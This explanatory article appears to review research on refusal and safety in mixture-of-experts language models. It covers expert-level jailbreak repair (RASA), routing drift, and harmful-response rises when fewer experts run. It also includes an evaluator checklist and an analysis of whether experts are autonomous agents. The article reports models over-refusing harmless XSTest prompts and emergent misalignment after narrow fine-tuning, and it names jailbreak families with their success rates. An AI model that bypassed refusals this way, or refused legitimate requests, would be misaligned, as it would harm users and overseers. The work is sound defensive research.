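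This is good evidence that the fully fine-tuned model's refusals depend on its new routing. It is weaker evidence of a shortcut, because routers and experts adapt to each other when trained together, so using the old routing with the new experts could damage any behaviour. Testing ordinary questions under the old routing would show whether it damages refusals more than other behaviour. Restoring the old routing is also an easier test for RASA, which is designed to keep routing stable. On these jailbreaks, full fine-tuning moved OLMoE's routing five to nine times as far from the original as RASA did.

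### Repairing experts with the routing held fixed

RASA alternates between training experts and training the router. It starts with pairs of prompts that make the same harmful request, one phrased plainly and one disguised. It keeps a pair only if the model refuses the plain version and answers the disguised one. For each expert, it then subtracts one selection frequency from the other:

$$\Delta_i = r_i(\text{disguised}) - r_i(\text{plain})$$

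An expert that runs on 30 per cent of the disguised prompts and 10 per cent of the plain ones scores 0.2. RASA selects the highest-scoring 10 to 15 per cent of experts and trains only those to produce refusals. The router's parameters stay frozen during this training, so it can reduce the error only by changing the selected experts.

Next, RASA freezes the experts and trains the router to treat disguised prompts like plain ones. If P̄ is the average of the router's probabilities over the plain prompts in one layer, and Q̄ is the average over the disguised ones, the loss for that layer is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

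$$D_{\text{KL}}(\bar P\,\|\,\bar Q) = \sum_i \bar P_i \ln\frac{\bar P_i}{\bar Q_i}$$

If four experts average 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on plain prompts and 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3 on disguised ones, the loss is 0.4 ln 2 − 0.1 ln 3, or about 0.17. It falls to zero when the two sets of averages match. The whole procedure runs for three rounds.

The experts that Liang and colleagues select and call "safety-critical" run more often when refusal fails, so they are not refusal experts. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, use the same term for experts that harmful prompts activate and that the model needs in order to respond safely, which is nearly the opposite. Readers comparing such studies have to check how each one defines the term.

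After training on all three jailbreaks, OLMoE gave harmless responses to 98 to 100 per cent of held-out test prompts, and Qwen3-30B-A3B's rate rose from 4–9 per cent to 100 per cent. On a separate collection of harmful requests, OLMoE scored 0.99, 0.97 and 0.87 on the three jailbreaks. General test scores mostly held steady. But training on one kind of jailbreak often failed to protect against another. For example, the Qwen model trained only on DeepInception gave harmless responses to 2 per cent of FlipAttack prompts.

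### Testing whether the selected experts matter

Liang and colleagues then tested whether the selected experts were necessary and sufficient for the improvement in OLMoE. When they put the original parameters back into those experts, the share of harmless responses fell from 1.00 to 0.31. When they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen experts, it fell only to 0.92. Copying only the repaired experts into the original model raised the share from 0.10 to 0.74.

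These results show that most of the improvement comes from the experts RASA changed rather than from its retrained router, but they don't show that RASA changed the right experts. Over all the batches for one kind of jailbreak, RASA selected only 234 to 265 of OLMoE's 1,024 experts. Most randomly chosen experts still had their original parameters, so "restoring" them changed nothing.

A better test is to train different experts. When Liang and colleagues applied RASA to an equal number of random experts, the models did just as well on the jailbreak used in training, but their refusal rates on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound risky, were 0.22 to 0.72 higher than with the selected experts. The researchers take this as another case of safety through altered routing. It may instead mean that many different sets of experts can learn to refuse, and that choosing them carefully limits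 the side effects. Restoring the original routing in the models with random experts would help decide between these explanations.

The location of the selected experts also fits poorly with the idea of a few specialists. Between 86 and 96 per cent of them were in the first four layers, which have 256 experts in total, so RASA selected at least three quarters of those 256 at some point in training.

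After RASA training on all three jailbreaks, the Qwen model refused 24 per cent of the harmless XSTest prompts, up from 5 per cent. Full fine-tuning raised the rate much more, to between 50 and 97 per cent. On jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation, a version of RASA trained on such conversations scored 0.68 with OLMoE and 0.76 with Qwen. An extended version scored only 0.45 to 0.55 against an automated attacker that adapts during the conversation. The largest model tested has 47 billion parameters. RASA works only if a model already refuses the plain form of a request.

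### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

A developer can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on ordinary instructions. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned three sparse models on 5,500 such instructions and measured how far the routers' probabilities on harmful prompts moved from their original values. The routing drifted, and the models gave more unsafe answers. Drift and unsafe answers correlated strongly over the course of training, but this alone is weak evidence that one causes the other, because any two quantities that rise during training will correlate.

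Their remedy, SafeMoE, provides stronger evidence. It penalises changes in routing on 100 harmful prompts during fine-tuning. When the fine-tuning data included some harmful examples, 62 per cent of OLMoE's responses to harmful requests were unsafe without the penalty and 5 per cent were unsafe with it. Routing may still not be the cause. Keeping the router's output steady also keeps part of the hidden state steady, which could protect refusals regardless of which experts run.

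Keeping the old routing preserves only the safety a model already has. When Liang and colleagues tested this method on OLMoE against the three jailbreaks, the share of harmless responses rose by only 0.06 to 0.08, because the original model was already vulnerable to them.

### Refusals with fewer experts

Pruning methods are designed to preserve a model's abilities, which may not include its refusals. *RAZOR* (2026), a paper on one such method, warns that removing experts can change safety-related responses even when average task performance does not drop.

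Running fewer experts for each token carries a similar risk, although it deletes nothing. In *SafeStart*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) tested a setting that runs about two thirds of the usual experts and had been recommended for speed on the basis of accuracy. They gave each model 472 harmful requests inside a template that included an instruction not to refuse. The table shows the percentage of responses that an automated judge labelled harmful.

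| Model | Experts run per token | Usual number | Fewer experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3 instead of 4 | 46.6 | 65.0 |
| OLMoE | 6 instead of 8 | 24.2 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 4 instead of 6 | 43.6 | 50.2 |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | 4 instead of 6 | 41.7 | 42.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3 instead of 4 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6 instead of 8 | 10.0 | 5.8 |
| Moonlight-16B | 4 instead of 6 | 86.9 | 81.6 |

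Harmful responses rose significantly in the first three models, while MMLU scores fell by less than two points, so accuracy tests would have missed the problem. A 4-bit version of Qwen1.5-MoE lost more accuracy, but its rate of harmful responses was 8.5 points lower, so a general loss of ability does not explain the rise.

The missing experts may have had no special role in refusal. In the four-expert layer from the first section, experts 1 and 2 have weights of 0.64 and 0.24 if the router does not renormalise them. Running only expert 1 lowers the total weight from 0.88 to 0.64, which usually shrinks the routed output relative to the residual stream. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested this effect separately from the loss of the experts. Shrinking the weights while running every expert raised harmful responses in all three affected models. Removing experts while keeping the total weight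 the same raised harmful responses only in Qwen1.5-MoE.

Most of the change arose while the models processed the prompt and produced the first token. SafeStart, the proposed remedy, therefore runs the usual number of experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer, and fewer after that. This brought the rate of harmful responses to within 1.3 points of the original in all three models and kept at least 85 per cent of the gain in generation speed at small batch sizes. SafeStart can fail when a template dictates the opening of the answer or puts the harmful task later.

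### Refusal outside the routed experts

If shared experts play a part in refusal, that part does not depend on the router. In *SEAL*, Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026) looked for safety-linked neurons in four models with shared experts. These neurons were 0.63 to 0.89 times as dense in the shared experts as in the routed ones.

The lowest ratio, 0.63, was in Qwen1.5-MoE, whose shared expert is as wide as the four routed experts that run with it. If the selected experts are typical, the shared expert supplies about 0.63/1.63, or 39 per cent, of the safety-linked neurons that run for each token. An evaluator who watched only the router would miss all the neurons in the shared expert. Meng and colleagues also built a defence on this finding, which trains small additions to the shared experts without changing the router. It reduced the success rate of attacks by up to 60 per cent.

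Refusal can also be localised in dense models. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that it depends on a single direction in a model's hidden states. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found that the same kind of direction explains much of the damage in their sparse models. Running fewer experts moved the hidden state of the last prompt token along this direction, towards the position typical of harmless prompts. Moving it back removed 97 per cent of the rise in harmful responses caused at the first token in Qwen1.5-MoE, and 71 per cent in OLMoE. Dense models share this weakness, although only sparse models can be made to run fewer experts.

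Components that look important for refusal may also be replaceable. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports removing 30 supposedly safety-critical components from a model that had already lost half its parameters. The model still refused 32.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.6 per cent after random removals.

### Misbehaviour learned from narrow data

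A model can keep refusing harmful requests and still behave badly in other ways. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can cause misbehaviour in unrelated areas, which they called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures emergent misalignment separately from the loss of refusals.

Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It appeared late in fine-tuning, after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so stopping earlier often avoided it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the results are sensitive to superficial properties of the data, such as response length.

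*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the misbehaviour to a few directions in the residual stream that exist before fine-tuning, an explanation that does not involve experts. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Sparse models also have a residual stream, so narrow training might change their general behaviour without any one expert causing the change. Fine-tuning matched sparse and dense models on the same data would show whether routing makes such a change more or less likely.

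### A checklist for evaluators

A basic test of refusals is cheap. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues estimate that generating and judging 1,416 responses takes minutes on a single graphics card. An evaluator of a sparse model should:

- Test the configuration that users will get, including the number of experts per token, the numerical precision, the serving software and the system prompt.
- Retest after any change to the experts or the router, including pruning, merging and fine-tuning on harmless data.
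- Compare answers to the same prompts before and after the change, and run the unchanged model several times to measure the noise. In the SafeStart experiments, reruns of an unchanged model differed by up to 2.75 points.
- Use plain requests, disguised requests and conversations of several turns. On plain requests, Qwen1.5-MoE gave harmful responses 7.6 per cent of the time with either number of experts, so a test without the template would have found nothing wrong.
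- Include harmless requests that sound risky, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful ones.
- Set an absolute standard as well as comparing with the original model. A compressed copy that perfectly matched Moonlight-16B would still give harmful responses to 87 per cent of the templated requests.
- Test honesty and other conduct separately from refusals.
- Read some of the answers, and don't rely on a single automated judge. For Qwen1.5-MoE, the judge found a rise of 18.4 points, while human annotators who counted only clearly harmful answers found 13.6.
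- Use routing data to decide where to investigate, and judge safety by the model's answers.

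## Judging whether an expert is an autonomous specialist

An autonomous specialist would be a component that can pursue a task in its field on its own. A model may be unable to refuse a request or answer a chemistry question without certain experts, but this does not by itself show that those experts do the work alone. Whether any part of a sparse model qualifies as an autonomous specialist depends on the criteria.

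### Six criteria

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions of an agent from computer science. Franklin and Graesser's definition describes a system that senses its environment and acts on it "over time, in pursuit of its own agenda". The paper does not require an agent to have mental states like a person's, so we can apply such definitions by looking at what a component receives, stores and does.

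The definitions suggest five criteria, and the word "specialist" adds competence in isolation:

- **Own input.** The component can take in information about its task without other components preparing it.
- **Memory across steps.** Something it stores at one step can change what it does at a later one.
- **Selection of actions.** It picks between alternatives that have different effects.
- **Control of its output.** The result depends mainly on this component.
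- **Competence when isolated.** It can still do its task without the rest of the system.
- **Persistent aims.** It works towards the same result in different contexts and changes its method when the first one fails.

A component can meet only some of these criteria. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) treats autonomy as a matter of degree, depending on self-direction, self-sufficiency and the setting in which people use the system.

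| Criterion | One standard expert | Expert subset | Whole model | Model with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own input | No. It receives a vector that other components prepared. | Yes, if it keeps the attention, routers and embeddings. It can then read text. | Yes. It reads the text it is given. | Yes. It can also search and open files. |
| Memory across steps | No. It stores nothing between tokens. | Yes, within a conversation, through attention. | Yes, within a conversation, through attention. | Yes. It can also save notes and read them later. |
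| Selection of actions | No. It returns a vector. | Limited to the text it writes. | Limited to the text it writes. | Yes, among the actions its software allows. |
| Control of its output | No. The layer adds other outputs, and later layers can cancel them all. | Yes, over its text. | Yes, over its text. | Yes, over its text and tool calls. |
| Competence when isolated | No. It cannot read or write text. | In its field, after suitable training. | Yes, in many fields. | Yes, while the tools work. |
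| Persistent aims | No. It cannot follow a task from one token to the next. | Unknown. | Partly. Trained tendencies carry over, but most goals come from the prompt. | Partly. A written goal can last for many steps, but other aims need testing. |

Even the last column does not meet a stricter standard of autonomy. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes Russell and Norvig's view that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge rather than its own percepts and learning. A model's parameters normally stay fixed during use, so it keeps what it learns from a task only while it can reread the text or notes.

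### Three words through two layers

The first column follows from how the layer works. An expert is a fixed function that receives one token's hidden state in one layer and returns one vector. *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls the whole expert layer a "token-wise mapping".

Suppose a model with two layers, four experts in each and k = 2 reads "Rivers flood banks", with one token per word. The routers might select these experts:

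| Token | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 1 and 3 | 2 and 4 |
| flood | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| banks | 2 and 4 | 1 and 3 |

For "banks", attention in layer 1 first mixes in information from the two earlier words. Experts 2 and 4 each receive the result, and the layer adds their weighted outputs to the residual stream. Attention in layer 2 draws on the earlier words again, and their hidden states now include the outputs of layer 1's experts. Experts 1 and 3 of layer 2 then add their own outputs. The final vector is

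$$h_{\text{banks}} = x + a_1 + (g_2 f_2 + g_4 f_4) + a_2 + (g'_1 f'_1 + g'_3 f'_3)$$

where x is the token's starting vector, a₁ and a₂ are what attention adds, f is an expert's output and g its weight. The primes mark layer 2.

Four expert outputs enter this sum directly, and four more, from layer 1 on "Rivers" and "flood", can affect it through a₂. So 8 of the 12 expert runs in the table can affect the prediction of the next word. The other four, from layer 2 on the first two words, cannot, because no later attention step carries their outputs to "banks".

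In a real model, credit is divided among far more experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B selects 8 experts in each of its 48 layers, so it adds 384 expert outputs to each token's residual stream. Herbst and colleagues point out that some of these outputs may be close to zero.

### No memory, actions or aims

Expert 2 in layer 1 ran on "flood" and again on "banks", but it kept nothing from the first run. Attention stores the record of the conversation in its keys and values.

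The expert's earlier output cannot return to it through attention either. Its output for "flood" enters the residual stream after attention in layer 1 has finished, so only later layers can move it to "banks". While a standard model processes a prompt, there is no path from an expert's output back to the same expert. During generation, the output may reach the expert again by influencing which token the model writes, since that token becomes new input, but hundreds of other expert outputs influence the same token.

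*Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) describes a method that limits how often a system swaps its loaded experts, because each swap takes time. The same experts stay in use for longer, but this does not give them a memory.

An expert does not select actions. The model turns the final vector into probabilities, and a sampling program picks a token. If the tokens form a request to use a tool, other software carries it out.

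An expert's parameters stay the same in every context, and they may always push predictions in one direction, such as towards closing an open bracket. This is a fixed response rather than an aim, which would require the expert to try something else when its first attempt failed. The expert can respond differently if the hidden state reflects the failure, but other parts of the network must first detect the failure and carry that information forward.

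### Experts that select themselves

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) remove the router in *Autonomy-of-Experts Models* and let the experts' own activations determine which of them run. They argue that a router's choice of expert for a token is a guess, because the router has no direct access to what the experts can do.

In a first experiment on already trained models, researchers removed the routers from Mixtral and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, ran every expert part of the way, and let only those with the strongest activations finish. With activations measured at the point that worked best for each model, Mixtral's MMLU score fell only from 70.4 to 66.7, but Phi-3.5-MoE's fell from 78.2 to 38.0, on a test where guessing gives 25. Activation strength was therefore a fairly good guide to suitable experts in Mixtral and a poor one in Phi-3.5-MoE.

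They then trained models to select experts this way from the start. Each expert's gate matrix becomes a product of two smaller matrices, BᵢAᵢ. Every expert computes the short vector Aᵢh, and its length is the expert's score:

$$s_i = \lVert A_i h\rVert$$

The k experts with the highest scores finish their computation, and a softmax over those scores gives their weights. If k = 2 and four experts score 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.2, the first two finish and get weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

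The researchers trained models with 732 million parameters on 100 billion tokens. Across eight tests, eight self-selecting versions averaged between 43.77 and 44.46, and the best of four routed models averaged 43.71. These gains are weak evidence of an improvement because every model scored close to chance on four of the tests, and those four account for about 80 per cent of the gap between the best self-selecting version and the usual routed model with a balancing loss. The lower training loss of most self-selecting versions is better evidence.

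The overhead rises with the number of experts, because even those that drop out compute Aᵢh for every token. With 8 experts per layer, the best-scoring version ran at 93 per cent of the routed model's training speed and used 13 per cent more memory. In a follow-up, *Coupling Experts and Routers in Mixture-of-Experts via an Auxiliary Loss*, Lv, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained models with 3 billion parameters and 64 experts per layer, and self-selection took 1.6 times as many training hours and 1.3 times the memory. With 15 billion parameters and 256 experts per layer, it was too resource-intensive to train.

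The follow-up therefore keeps the router. It treats each expert's row in the router matrix as a sample token and penalises the model if that token activates another expert more strongly than the expert it represents. The penalty slowed training by less than 1 per cent and raised the 15-billion-parameter model's MMLU score from 63.5 to 64.6.

"Autonomy" in this work means self-selection. A large activation shows only that the input strongly matches the expert's matrix, although the 2025 paper describes the expert as "aware of its own capacity". The expert does not check whether its output would be right. Whether it runs also depends on the other experts' scores. A score of 1 was enough in the example above, but it would not be if two other experts scored 3.

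Liu and colleagues remove this last dependence on the other experts. In their design, an expert runs whenever its score exceeds its own learned bias by a set amount. Their largest model, with about 0.9 billion parameters, reached a perplexity of 19.97, compared with 24.58 for a routed model that did about the same computation. *Self-Routing* (Mohamud, Wagner and Ravanelli, 2026) uses part of the hidden state as the scores, and its models remain competitive with those that have a learned router. Designers can evidently use a router, the experts themselves or the hidden state to select which experts run, but none of these choices gives memory, actions or aims to an expert.

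### The case for more than a fixed function

An expert's input is one token's hidden state, but that state can carry information about much more than the token. The vector for the last word of a long prompt may reflect an instruction at the beginning, the subject, and what the model has written so far. An expert deep in the network may therefore receive something close to a summary of the preceding text. However, attention and earlier layers determine what the summary contains, and the expert has no access to anything they left out.

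Trained subsets of experts can also work without the others, as EMO's do. But each subset keeps the model's attention, embeddings and routers, so it is a smaller language model. This is why the subset column of the table resembles the column for the whole model.

A group of experts spread over many layers is harder to rule out as an autonomous specialist than a single expert, because the single expert's memory limit does not apply to the group. An expert in layer 10 can write information that attention carries to an expert in layer 20 at a later token. Such a group could in principle help to hold a goal and track progress towards it.

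A researcher could test this with a task that takes many steps and includes a setback, such as repairing a program when the first fix fails. Several results together would support the idea:

- Without the group, the model abandons the goal but can still do each step when someone asks for it separately.
- Removing other experts that the router selects equally often does not have this effect.
- When the researcher inserts outputs that the same group produced under a different goal, the model switches to that goal and finds new steps towards it.
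- All of this holds across different wordings and subjects.

This would be important evidence, but about the whole network, because the group could hold a goal only because attention carried its outputs from token to token and later layers used them. The goal might also depend on only some of the neurons in an expert, since Zhou and colleagues found that different subjects rely on largely different neurons even within the experts they share. Refusals are similarly spread across routed experts, shared experts and a direction in the residual stream.

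### Several experts or several agents

In a system made of several complete models, by contrast, the members can meet most of the criteria. Each can have its own instructions, conversation history and tools, and they exchange messages. *Collective Reasoning for Safe Autonomous Systems* (2023) uses "expert" in this sense, ranking whole autonomous systems by the quality of their features. Under one of its rules, the most expert system passes its belief, such as that it has detected an object, to the rest of the group. Under another, the group adopts the most common belief.

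Such systems can hold conflicting beliefs, and a designer can let one reject another's message. A mixture-of-experts layer only adds up its experts' outputs, and the experts do not exchange messages.

The number of agents does not depend on the number of experts. Ten agents with different instructions can run on one sparse model, and they all use the same pool of experts. Calling one agent the "legal reviewer" does not reserve any experts for it. The label also does not make the agent's judgement independent, because agents that share a model are likely to share its mistakes.

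### Responsibility, permission and trust

Suppose a hospital uses a sparse model in which researchers have labelled one expert "drug doses". The hospital cannot give that expert permission to prescribe, because the expert only returns vectors. A prescription would come from the whole model through a tool. The hospital can restrict that tool and require a pharmacist to approve each dose.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings show why permissions should be based on the deployed system. They rated ChatGPT-3.5 without tools lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, both for autonomy and for influence on its surroundings. Both models are now old, but the ratings apply to a model together with its tools and setting. They note that adding tools, memory or a new environment can change the rating of the same underlying model, and they recommend regular reassessment. These changes need not alter any of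 the model's experts or their labels.

If the model gives a wrong dose, removing the labelled expert and rerunning the case may show that the expert contributed to the error. That helps engineers repair the model, but the people who trained, tested and deployed the system remain responsible.

An expert's label is no reason to trust an answer either. A wrong dose contains much the same kinds of words as a right one, so the router may well select the same expert for both. In the EMO paper, Wang and colleagues suggest that labels could instead help developers decide when to look more closely, for example if a model answers a mathematics question while relying heavily on experts associated with creative writing. A false alarm would only lead to an extra check, but a hospital that skipped the pharmacist because the "drug doses" expert had run could harm a patient.
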